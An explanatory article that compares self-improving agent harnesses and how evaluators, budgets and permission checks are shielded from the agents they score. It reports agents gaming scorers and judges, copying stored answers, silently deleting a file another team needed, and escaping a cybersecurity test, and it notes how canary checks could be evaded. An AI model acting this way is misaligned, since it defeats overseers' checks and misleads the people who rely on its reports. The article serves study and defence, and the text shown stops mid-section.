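| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this list mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than everyday work does, so the rates aren't estimates of how often an agent would game a real goal. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise, so the same completion condition can be fairly safe with one model and close to worthless with another.

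In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A script that measured free space would have passed the run, even though it measures the disk directly and the agent's messages couldn't change the result.

The transcript is useful in such cases because it shows how the agent reached the result. Gabor and colleagues found that a model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, while extra tests that the agent had never seen added little. Park and Choi point out that this fits their own result, because the evidence of that kind of cheating is in the transcript. A harness can use both a script to check that the space is free or the tests pass, and a model to review the agent's steps. If either check fails, the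 run should continue or go to a person.

The script also needs protection from the agent. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Before running a coding task's tests, the harness can restore them from a copy that the agent can't write to. This stops the agent from passing by editing or deleting tests, but it could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

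## HarnessBank: an agent system that rewrites its own harness

A harness can protect a task's tests from the agent only if the agent can't edit the harness. Some recent systems let a model rewrite an agent's harness to improve the agent, while the weights of the agent's model (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can change the prompts, the loop and the settings. A language model can suggest many such changes, but it is harder to find out which ones help.

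*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system, now called HarnessBank, that uses two models. The task agent attempts the tasks, and in the main experiments it runs on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The task agent doesn't strictly rewrite its own harness. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 working through Claude Code, serves as the evolver, which reads the task agent's transcripts and edits its harness.

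### The kernel and the editable surface

HarnessBank divides the harness H into two parts,

H = K ∪ X,

where K is the kernel, which no patch may change, and X is the editable surface. The kernel contains the code that measures and scores runs, the machinery of the search itself, and the interface to the product that the agent belongs to. The editable surface has four parts:

- prompts
- knowledge, such as written skills and stored memories
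- the runtime, meaning the control loop with its recovery and finishing steps
- configuration, meaning numbers such as the limit on steps

Code rejects any patch that touches the kernel. Every accepted patch has a switch that is off by default, so with all switches off the harness is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

One of the editable files, a "judge prompt", fits badly with this division. Luo and colleagues describe it as internal to evaluation, and none of their example patches changes it. But a model judge grades the answers on two of their benchmarks, and if the file contains that judge's prompt, it belongs in the kernel.

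### One round of the search

With invented function names, the search looks roughly like this:

```
base = run(original, train_tasks, times=3)         # code
failures = diagnose(base.transcripts)              # MODEL (evolver)
while rounds < 20 and dry_rounds < 10:             # code: stopping rule
    for patch in write_patches(failures):          # MODEL: three or four
        if touches_kernel(patch): continue         # code
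        if clearly_worse(patch, sample): continue  # code: cheap first test
        result = run(patch, train_tasks, times=3)  # code: reruns crashes
        if not activated(patch, result): continue  # code
        if result.mean > base.mean:                # code
            archive.keep_if_best(patch, result)    # code
    failures = diagnose(latest_transcripts())      # MODEL
final_test(archive.best(), sealed_tasks)           # code: significance test
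```

On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of difficult research questions, the evolver found two common failures. The task agent often used up its tokens on reasoning and returned an empty reply, and it often submitted an answer without checking it. The evolver wrote a patch for each: one turns off the model's extended reasoning after such an empty reply, and the other makes the agent check its answer before submitting it. On the training tasks, the first patch raised the score by 6.1 percentage points, the second by 9.8, and the two together by 15.8, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains.

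Before code attributes a gain to a patch, it checks that the evaluation was valid. A sandbox crash isn't the agent's fault, so code repairs the environment and reruns the attempt up to twice. Luo and colleagues give an example in which counting crashes as failures reverses the ranking of two harnesses. One harness solves the first of two tasks 90% of the time and the second 10%, for an average of 50%. The other solves each task 40% of the time. If the sandbox crashes in 80% of attempts at the first task, the measured averages are 14% for the first harness and 24% for the second.

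Code also checks that the patch took effect, using a signal that each patch records when it activates. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the average score rose with a patch for shortening the context, but the patch had never activated, so the rise was noise.

The last check applies one of two standards to the size of the gain. A patch can guide the search if it raises the average score on the training tasks above the original harness's, but it counts as a real improvement only if it passes a significance test. Luo and colleagues write that a patch enters the archive only after clearing every check, but their algorithm uses the average to decide, and the harness that won on Terminal-Bench 2 had not passed the significance test on the training tasks.

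The archive is a grid. Its rows are the four parts of the editable surface, and its columns are kinds of failure, such as empty replies or unchecked answers. Each cell keeps only the best patch of its kind. To enter a cell, a patch must beat the original harness and any patch already there. The next round builds on the best harness so far and tries adding patches from other cells.

Sorting patches by failure is meant to keep the search from fitting particular training tasks or making only small changes to the prompt. On four benchmarks, the winning harness combined patches from different cells, but nearly all the winning patches changed the runtime. No run left out the archive, so it's hard to know how much the grid contributed.

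The evolver decides which failure a patch addresses, and it can be wrong. On AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, it diagnosed a lack of knowledge, but adding knowledge brought no significant gain. A wrong diagnosis wastes a trial but can't inflate the patch's score, because the scoring code doesn't use the diagnosis.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if ten rounds in a row produce no patch that beats the original harness. Code then runs the best harness on a sealed test, a set of tasks not used in the search.

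### The significance test

For each task, code takes the success rate with the patch and subtracts the rate without it. If the differences on n tasks have a given mean and standard deviation, the test statistic is

z = mean gain / (standard deviation / √n),

and the gain counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. Using the same tasks for both harnesses keeps differences in difficulty between tasks out of the comparison.

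Suppose a patch gains 0.10 on average over 20 tasks, or ten percentage points. With a standard deviation of 0.20,

z = 0.10 / (0.20 / √20) ≈ 2.24,

and the patch passes. With a standard deviation of 0.30, z is about 1.49 and it fails. The second patch may be just as good, but its effect varies more from task to task, so 20 tasks are too few to tell. With that much variation, the same average gain would need 35 tasks.

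The test has a known weakness when a search uses it many times. A useless patch has about a 2.5% chance of reaching 1.96 by luck. If a search tests 40 useless patches independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975^40 ≈ 0.64.

HarnessBank could try even more patches, 60 to 80 over 20 rounds of three or four each. The results for real patches aren't independent, because code compares every patch with the same original scores on the same tasks. That probably lowers the chance of a false success somewhat, but it would still be high.

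Running each surviving patch three times on the full training set reduces the effect of luck on its score. Luo and colleagues estimate that with one run per task, a patch with no effect would appear to gain at least three points about a quarter of the time. But more runs don't correct for picking the best of many patches, and they don't stop the search from fitting the training tasks.

The sealed test is a much better defence against both problems. Code chooses one harness on the training tasks and then tests it on the sealed ones, so a harness that is no real improvement has about a 2.5% chance of passing, however many patches the search tried. This holds only if no information about the sealed tasks reaches the evolver. Luo and colleagues leave enforcing this mechanically to future work, so for now the separation seems to depend on the compliance of the agent that runs the whole procedure.

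The harness also has to be chosen before anyone looks at the results on the sealed tasks. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents, the harness selected during training gained 9.2 points on the sealed tasks, while another variant gained 11.5. Luo and colleagues rightly kept 9.2 as their result, because switching to the better variant would have turned the sealed tasks into training tasks.

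Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, object that HarnessBank reuses its training tasks throughout the search, so its comparisons there aren't independent. They derive a stricter rule for accepting patches as the search goes along. If each round uses m fresh tasks, then with probability 1 − δ none of N comparisons overstates a patch's gain by more than

√(2 ln(N/δ) / m).

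For 40 comparisons and δ = 0.05, a measured gain of 0.10 exceeds this margin only if each round has about 1,340 fresh tasks, more than BrowseComp-Plus contains. The rule is conservative because it does not use the standard deviation, but it indicates roughly how much data a search would need to confirm each step, and why HarnessBank applies its strict test only at the end.

### Gains on seven benchmarks

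The table shows success rates on the sealed tasks with the original and evolved harnesses. Gains are in percentage points, and because of rounding, some differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the rates shown.

| Benchmark | Original | Evolved | Gain on sealed tasks | z | Gain on training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 41.3% | 56.7% | 15.5 | 6.44 | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 16.9% | 30.8% | 13.9 | 3.96 | 15.8 |
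| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 58.1% | 71.8% | 13.7 | 2.65 | 15.8 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 54.3% | 66.0% | 11.7 | 3.66 | 10.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.1% | 45.4% | 9.3 | 2.71 | 6.3 |
| GDPval | 43.7% | 52.9% | 9.2 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 47.4% | 52.6% | 5.1 | 0.78 | 13.9 |

Six of the seven gains pass the test, and four still pass under a strict correction for running seven tests, which would raise the threshold to about 2.69. The gains on new tasks are also close to those on the training tasks, and they would have been much smaller if the patches had been chosen by luck. The improvements are therefore very likely real, at least for this model and this starting point.

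SWE-bench is the exception. Its winning harness has a rule that the agent must change its approach after three identical tool calls, much like the rules OpenHands uses to detect a stuck agent. The gain fell from 13.9 points in training to 5.1 on the sealed tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and rule out overfitting, but 26 sealed tasks are too few to distinguish the two, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −8 to +18 points. A gain of 5.1 points would need roughly 165 tasks to pass.

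The AppWorld result is also less certain than a z of 6.44 suggests. When Luo and colleagues reran the original harness on AppWorld, its score changed by about nine points. A shift that affects most tasks at once doesn't show up in the standard deviation across tasks, so the test doesn't account for it. The gain of 15.5 points is still larger than the shift.

The original harness was deliberately minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement. Qwen's developers report 59.3% for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2, well above the evolved harness's 45.4%. They used a different harness, Terminus-2, with a three-hour time limit and powerful machines, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A good hand-built harness may already include much of what HarnessBank found.

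Some of the patches are more than obvious fixes, though. One is the patch for empty replies on LiveCodeBench. Simply raising the model's token limit from 8,192 to 131,072 gained 6.5 points on the training tasks, and turning off extended reasoning altogether gained 8.6. The evolver's patch, which turns reasoning off only after an empty reply, gained 14.8.

### Patches for different models

Luo and colleagues repeated the search on AppWorld with two other models doing the tasks. The 27B model often stopped without answering, and a patch that made it check and finish its work helped. The other two more often gave careless wrong answers, so the evolver wrote a checklist for them to use before submitting. The table shows what each patch gained on the sealed tasks.

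| Task model | Check and finish | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Luo and colleagues call this a "matching law", in which the best patch depends on how a model fails, not on its size or maker. Three models on one benchmark are thin evidence for a law, but the pattern is clear enough that a company should retest its old patches after changing the model.

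### Where other systems draw the line

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) goes further in what it lets a model edit. The idea comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Zhou replaces the proof with trial runs. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays text-based games and rewrites both the harness it plays with and the strategy it uses for rewriting.

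The model can change everything in the harness except the interface through which tasks arrive. Outside the harness, it can't change the evaluation, the split between training and test tasks, or the top-level code that runs the changes of strategy. Code rejects edits outside the permitted folder. The model also has a shell, so this check has to cover shell commands as well as the file tools.

Zhou is less clear about what controls the choice of the final version. The main text describes that step as editable, but the appendix describes it as fixed. During the search, the model picks which versions to keep, guided by scores that code computes, so Zhou doesn't separate proposing a change from accepting it as strictly as HarnessBank does.

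With the evolved harness, the model's progress rose from 42.0% to 81.3% in BabyAI, an instruction-following game, and from 11.6% to 44.6% in Crafter, a survival game. In NLE, a very hard dungeon game, it rose from zero to 0.2%. These runs used the same tasks as the search, with new random starting positions. On two kinds of held-out puzzles, success rose from 3% to 98% and from 18% to 100%. Letting the model rewrite its own strategy helped in the games but made little difference on the held-out puzzles.

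In one of the puzzle harnesses, the model ended up choosing only the target, while a path-finding algorithm worked out the route. Zhou had ruled out replacing the model with a search program, and it's debatable whether this harness follows that rule. An agent that can edit its harness can therefore also move decisions from the model into code.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which teaches agents to recognise impossible tasks, comes from a different team than HarnessBank and sets tighter limits on what the optimiser may change. The optimiser may change prompts, memory, skills, control logic and the harness's own tools, but not the tools that act on the environment, the task descriptions, the scoring rules, the data splits or the execution budgets, which allow 30 turns per task and 8,192 tokens per reply.

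After every four edits, code compares the agent's results on a fixed validation set with its earlier results. It accepts the new harness only if the agent declines at least as many impossible tasks as before, handles at least as many matched pairs (one possible task and one impossible) correctly, and improves on at least one of these two counts. The rule has no significance test, and code runs each task only once, so small accepted gains may be noise.

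HERA substantially improved GPT-5.6 Luna's results on 60 held-out pairs of possible and impossible tasks. The agent declined 83.3% of the impossible tasks, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of the possible ones, up from 68.3%. Just telling it to decline impossible tasks had made it worse at the possible ones. A simpler variant of HERA did slightly better at getting both tasks in a pair right, at 73.3% compared with 70.0% for the full method.

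The same harness also helped all 19 other models the team tried, with an average gain of 15.3 points on impossible tasks. Many models seem to share the weakness of not noticing that a task is impossible, and a patch should help any model that has the weakness it fixes. This would reconcile the result with HarnessBank's finding that patches suit particular models.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows the fewest edits. On two of its benchmarks, the evolver may change only a folder of skills, which are written procedures the agent can load. On the third, MCP-Atlas, it may also edit the system prompt and add to the agent's memory. Tools and evaluation files are read-only. The table compares the four systems.

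| System | May edit | May not edit | How a change gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessBank | Prompts, knowledge, control loop, settings | Scoring, search machinery, product interface | Higher average in training, with a significance test at the end |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The whole task harness and the strategy for rewriting it | Task interface, top-level code, evaluation, data splits | The model chooses, guided by scores |
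| HERA | Prompts, memory, skills, harness tools, control logic | Environment tools, tasks, scoring, data splits, budgets | No loss on two validation measures and a gain on at least one |
| *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* | Skills, and on one benchmark the prompt and memory | Tools and evaluation files | Code applies each update |

### Which model needs to be good

Lin and colleagues used these narrow limits to separate the ability to write useful updates from the ability to benefit from them. Seven models each served as the evolver. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst evolvers differed by at most 3.1 points, and no model was best on every benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced a larger gain than Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench (3.8 points compared with 2.3) and a smaller one on MCP-Atlas (1.0 compared with 3.6).

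The model doing the tasks mattered more. The table gives each model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified before any updates, and its largest gain on each benchmark across three evolvers.

| Task model | SWE-bench before | SWE-bench gain | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
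| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability benefit most from the updates, because strong models already solve most of the tasks they can and weak ones don't use the updates properly. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, and when it did, it followed the skill 14% of the time. For Opus, the figures were 96% and 76%. The greater benefit for middling models is clear on SWE-bench, weaker on MCP-Atlas and hard to see on SkillsBench, which has only 86 tasks.

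They advise spending money on the model that does the tasks rather than on the evolver. That seems reasonable for written skills, because the model can ignore them, which may limit how much a stronger evolver can add. HarnessBank's winning patches mostly changed the control loop, which runs whether or not the model follows instructions. A stronger evolver might matter more there, but neither team tested that.

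### Why the evaluator and the budgets belong in the kernel

A search of this kind keeps whatever raises the score. If the scoring code were editable, a patch that marked every task as passed would outscore any patch that improved the harness. It would also satisfy HarnessBank's checks, because the evaluation would run, the patch would activate and the gain would be large and consistent. A patch could also inflate the score by accident, though by less, if it counted a timed-out test as a pass, and later rounds would build on it.

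Wei and colleagues therefore prevent the system from changing the scoring, the verification of outcomes or the records behind them. The same reasoning applies to the significance threshold and the sealed tasks. The agent may still revise its own provisional checks, such as a reminder to test its work before submitting it.

Budgets need protection because a harness can raise its score just by using more compute. The larger token limit alone added 6.5 points on LiveCodeBench. HERA's harness roughly doubled the API cost for the median model and tripled its token use, even with fixed limits on turns and reply length. Without such limits, a search that selects only for success would tend towards expensive harnesses. HarnessBank allows patches to change the step limit, and its winning harness for LiveCodeBench appears to include such a change, so extra compute may explain part of that harness's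 gain. A sensible compromise is to set the total budget in the kernel and let patches divide it.

Permission checks should also be in the kernel, though HarnessBank's description of it doesn't mention them. The shop's $200 ceiling prevents the refund agent from completing some requests. If a benchmark counts only completed requests, a patch that deletes `permitted` raises the score, and the search keeps it. Wei and colleagues add that an agent that can create a new tool shouldn't automatically get the authority to use it.

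A harness can still exploit weaknesses in a protected evaluator, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such a harness would pass their tests. The risk is greater when the evaluator is a model, because a model can approve a bad change even if no one has tampered with it.

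## Overruling the model judge in a self-improving agent

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples of bad changes that the scoring failed to catch, drawn from several months of running self-improving agents in production. Most of the agents reviewed contracts and compliance documents. A model rewrote the agent's prompt, the harness ran the agent on a set of test cases, and the new prompt was kept if the score improved. In some test sets, a model judge decided which answers passed. A second loop rewrote the instructions of a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores.

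### How three bad changes got in

In an early version of the code-quality loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge wrote ordinary prose and left out the rating fields that the software expected, so the software entered a 3 for every rating. A constant 3 was slightly closer to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the selection step picked the placeholder guide. A person found the mistake afterwards.

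Another bad change began with a data error. Human reviewers had labelled the contract clauses, but the program that imported their labels looked for a particular string and recorded "no violation" whenever it was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. When the agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, the scoring counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to fix the supposed fault, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

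In the third case, the optimiser exploited the judge. The judge was a model that compared the agent's explanation of each violation with the reviewer's, and it gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser wrote a new prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of these keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations.

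Wahi presents these cases as reasons to distrust model judges, but only the keyword case is clearly the judge's fault. Ordinary code filled in the 3s and reversed the labels, and the optimiser followed those errors too.

Selecting for a score doesn't always encourage cheating, though. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that a search had selected by a numeric grade. On 38 test settings outside the search, all about writing fast low-level code, the original agent cheated in 55% and the latest in 32%.

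### Five layers of checks

Wahi's current system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles. The Critic diagnoses failures, the Optimizer drafts a patch to the prompt, and the Teacher grades the patch. All three are models without tools. Only the Orchestrator can run tests, change files or apply a patch. Five layers of checks surround these roles:

| Layer | What it does | Failure it addresses |
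|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed test environment | Runs the agent without file tools, in a folder cleared of old results | Copying stored answers |
| 2. Separate roles | Gives the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher only what the Orchestrator sends them, and starts them afresh each iteration | An optimiser that looks for answers or approves its own work |
| 3. Mechanical checks | Reject a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits, tells the agent to use tools, or breaks the prompt's format or declared output | Broken prompts and memorised cases |
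| 4. Held-out cases | Set aside about a fifth of the cases and report only the overall pass rate on them | Overfitting to the training cases |
| 5. Canary cases | Add a case that no honest agent can pass | Any kind of access to the answers |

The first layer is a response to agents that copied the expected answers from old result files in their working folder. These agents scored 100% on all six affected test sets, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean runs also removed the agents' file tools, which may explain part of the gap. Four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a file it could no longer open. An instruction to skip the file fixed two of these cases when the Optimizer put it below the original instruction, and all four when it was placed above the original and marked as taking priority.

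The canary layer began by accident, when one reference answer in a set of 47 contract cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so a score of 47 out of 47 showed that the agents had seen the answers. Wahi now plants such canary cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a warning. An agent that deliberately failed the canary would escape detection.

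The held-out cases provide less protection than they seem to. Seven of the ten test sets have fewer than 20 cases and get no held-out set. In the largest, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test set can change the result by one case. The same judge grades the training and held-out cases, so the keyword trick would have raised the held-out score too.

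These layers would clearly stop only one of the three bad changes, the empty scoring guide, because the mechanical checks test whether the declared output has changed. Counting an unreadable answer as a failure instead of a 3 would have been a simpler fix. None of the layers checks the reference answers, so the tax rules could still disappear. The Teacher might flag a passage full of keywords, but it might also approve it.

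Wahi calls the layers deterministic, meaning that code and configuration fix their behaviour. But the paper also describes the Orchestrator, which runs the checks, as an agent. If a model decides whether to run a check, the check is a soft constraint.

### A rejection that the model can't overturn

Let M be 1 if a patch passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

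M × T = 1,

and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall afterwards. A mechanical rejection therefore overrides the Teacher's approval, and the Teacher's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection. The Teacher can still reject a patch that passes the checks, so each side has a veto and neither can approve a patch alone. After a rejection, the Optimizer receives the reason and can revise its patch up to three times.

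This rule exists because a patch is text, which can persuade a model but can't change a count of edits. The order also saves compute, because the mechanical checks use almost none. Rerunning the largest test set used about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used 15,000.

An extra veto can only reduce the number of accepted patches, good or bad. Suppose the Optimizer proposes 50 good patches and 50 bad ones, and the Teacher alone would approve 45 of the good and 20 of the bad. If the mechanical checks pass 80% of good patches and 50% of bad ones, independently of the Teacher, the system accepts 36 good patches and 10 bad ones, so the checks have blocked 9 good patches and 10 bad ones. That is reasonable if a bad patch does at least as much harm as a good one does good. The checks stop fewer bad patches if they mostly reject ones the Teacher would have rejected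 anyway, so they are most useful where the Teacher is weak.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff on trading tasks, where agents revise their own written skills. Gates that tested each revision for improvements and regressions cut the rate of harmful accepted updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Agents with gates did better on new tasks, but the gates helped mainly by accepting fewer updates. They didn't make validation any better at predicting results on new tasks.

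Wahi also describes good work that crude checks rejected. One patch changed the agent's output from a single record to a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list, and that was enough to roll back the patch or halt the run. Another check requires the words an agent quotes to overlap with the reviewer's selection by at least half. If the reviewer marked 30 different words and the agent quotes only the 14 that matter, the overlap is 14/30 ≈ 0.47 and the answer fails. A patch that made the agent quote concisely would lower the agent's score.

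The layers logged 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty iterations. Six were patches that had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Of the other seven, three told the agent to use tools, two added too many examples, one was the empty scoring guide, and one involved a canary. Wahi counts all 13 as bad changes prevented, which is too generous because the paper elsewhere credits a person with catching the empty guide. Also, both patches with too many examples arose because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. Nobody tested whether those patches would have helped, so the number of good changes lost is unknown.

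### Open failures and limited evidence

Wahi lists three failures that still have no mechanical fix. In one, a judge ranks problems in the wrong order. An agent had flagged an unlawful 36-month contract term, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. In another, a judge fails a sound explanation because it lacks an expected phrase.

Model judges can be too lenient, and the proposed remedies haven't been tested. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi proposes capping the score whenever a serious defect is present and having separate models argue for and against the code.

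Four rounds of rewriting the code judge's guide brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 to 28 of the 54 repositories (42.6% to 51.9%), but that was only three more than at the start. A model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores, so these percentages mostly measure agreement between models.

All of this evidence comes from one team using one family of models on two kinds of work, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Each pass rate comes from a single run, and the team did not compare the system with one that lacked the layers. Wahi leaves PROCTOR's actual improvements to another paper.

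*The Blind Curator* (2026), a controlled study, supports part of the argument. It added errors to a reliable score that an agent used to decide which of its skills to discard. The process still worked when random errors went in both directions, but it stopped working when too many failures were passed as successes, however much data the agent collected. Suppose an agent discards skills that succeed less than half the time, and one skill succeeds 30% of the time. If the judge passes 40% of failures, the skill appears to succeed 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58% of the time, so the agent keeps it, and more data doesn't correct the error. If the judge instead gets a random 20% of all verdicts wrong, the skill appears to succeed 38% of the time and the agent still discards it.

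Model judges can do well in other settings. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge that read only the text of evolved skills ranked 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as executable tests. The system did not use the judge's scores to choose which updates to keep, so the skills could not adapt to the judge. The Teacher's task in PROCTOR is harder because each rejection gives the Optimizer information about what the Teacher will accept. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) adds that a judge without reference answers can evaluate only what it could roughly solve itself.

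### Two safe updates that are unsafe together

PROCTOR examines one patch at a time. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Its example is a bank's agent whose prompt lists the members of an authorised group and whose memory lists bank accounts. A rule gives the group access to the listed accounts. If one update adds Bob to the group and another adds an account called BoA to the memory, Bob gains access to BoA.

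| Members in the prompt | Accounts in memory | Can Bob use BoA? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | No |
| Bob added | Original | No |
| Original | BoA added | No |
| Bob added | BoA added | Yes |

The rule itself grants the access here. The failure is that nobody decided Bob should have it.

A check that compares each update with the original harness covers only the second and third rows, so it passes both updates, however strict it is. Testing the whole harness after the second update could reveal the problem only if a test included Bob asking for that account. Testing every combination soon requires many tests. With ten versions each of memory, prompts and tools, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations across components, and one more version of the tools adds 120.

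To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues had existing methods generate updates to the memory, prompts, skills and tools of an agent running on Qwen3-32B, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, they ran each request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair qualified only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and still did its job with each one alone.

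| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present, 15 of them among 138 qualifying sets on AgentDojo.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages aren't estimates for deployed agents. The AgentDojo pairs all come from 60 variants of one refund calculation and a pool of 11 updates. The researchers don't mention repeating the runs, so some misbehavior that appeared only in the fourth condition could be random, although they looked for evidence in each run that both updates were involved. Every pair in the first two benchmarks included a new tool, so adding a tool may need the closest check.

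### Checking combinations as they occur

The monitor that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps a list of groups of updates that might interact. They store it as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. When a new update arrives, code looks at groups close to it in the network and proposes new ones, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, removes the implausible ones. The monitor then works roughly like this while the agent runs, with invented function names:

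```
def before_action(action, active):            # updates in use for this decision
    for group in groups_containing(active):   # code
        if group <= active:                   # code: all members are in use
            if not is_safe(action, group):    # safety checker
                return refuse(action)         # code
    return execute(action)                    # code
```

In the bank example, the new prompt and the new memory would form a group. If Bob asks for his own balance and the agent doesn't retrieve the BoA entry, the monitor does nothing. If he asks for BoA and the agent retrieves the entry, both members of the group are in use, so the checker examines the action before it takes effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also recommends checking an update when the system accepts it and again when the agent uses it.

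The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 unsafe pairs, leaving 3. SHE and HarnessLens, two methods that test updates before accepting them, left 12 and 14, respectively. The table compares the monitor with a checker that examines every action.

| Benchmark | Failures left, monitor | Failures left, every action | Actions the monitor checked | Extra time per task, monitor | Extra time per task, every action |
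|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 1 | 33.6% | 32.5 s | 103.9 s |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0 | 0 | 20.1% | 28.1 s | 139.5 s |
| Agent Security Bench | 1 | 0 | 24.6% | 19.8 s | 80.5 s |

Half a minute per task is still a noticeable delay. With the monitor, the agent did its job in 54.5% to 63.3% of the qualifying pairs, slightly more than with the checker that examined every action. The same pairs weren't reported without a safety mechanism, so it's unclear how many tasks the monitor prevented. The monitor also can't catch a combination missing from its list. Searching a smaller part of the network left four failures on AgentDojo instead of two, while searching a larger part caught no more and raised the share of checked actions to 47.6%.

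The safety checker used the benchmark's own definition of a violation, so the experiment tests whether the monitor checks at the right moments, but not whether a company could recognise a violation in its own work. A bank would have to supply its own definition. If it could list who may use which account, ordinary code could check every access against the list, and Bob's request would fail regardless of which updates the agent had accepted. The monitor is more useful when no such list exists and the checker is a model that is too slow or expensive to run on every action.

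## Which harness parts still help stronger models

Every part of a harness adds overhead. The monitor for unsafe combinations, for example, adds half a minute per task. A part that is necessary for one model may be useless for a better one, so the best division of work between code and model could change with each upgrade. Fan and colleagues tested this by varying three parts of their harness and keeping the rest the same, including the permission gates and the stuck detection.

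### One loop, 176 settings

The agent ran in a basic ReAct loop. The experiments varied whether it kept a written plan, which tools it had, and what the harness did when the record grew too long. The four models were Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion weights) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion). The tasks were 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

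Each of the four models ran both benchmarks under 22 settings, for a total of 176 combinations. Twenty of the settings paired five ways of managing the record with four sizes of context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The other two removed the plan or left the agent with only a shell.

To find out why the results differed, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label what the agent was doing at each step, such as looking for the relevant code or testing a fix. Human annotators who labelled a sample agreed with GPT-5.5's labels about 94% of the time.

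### How a plan changes where runs stop

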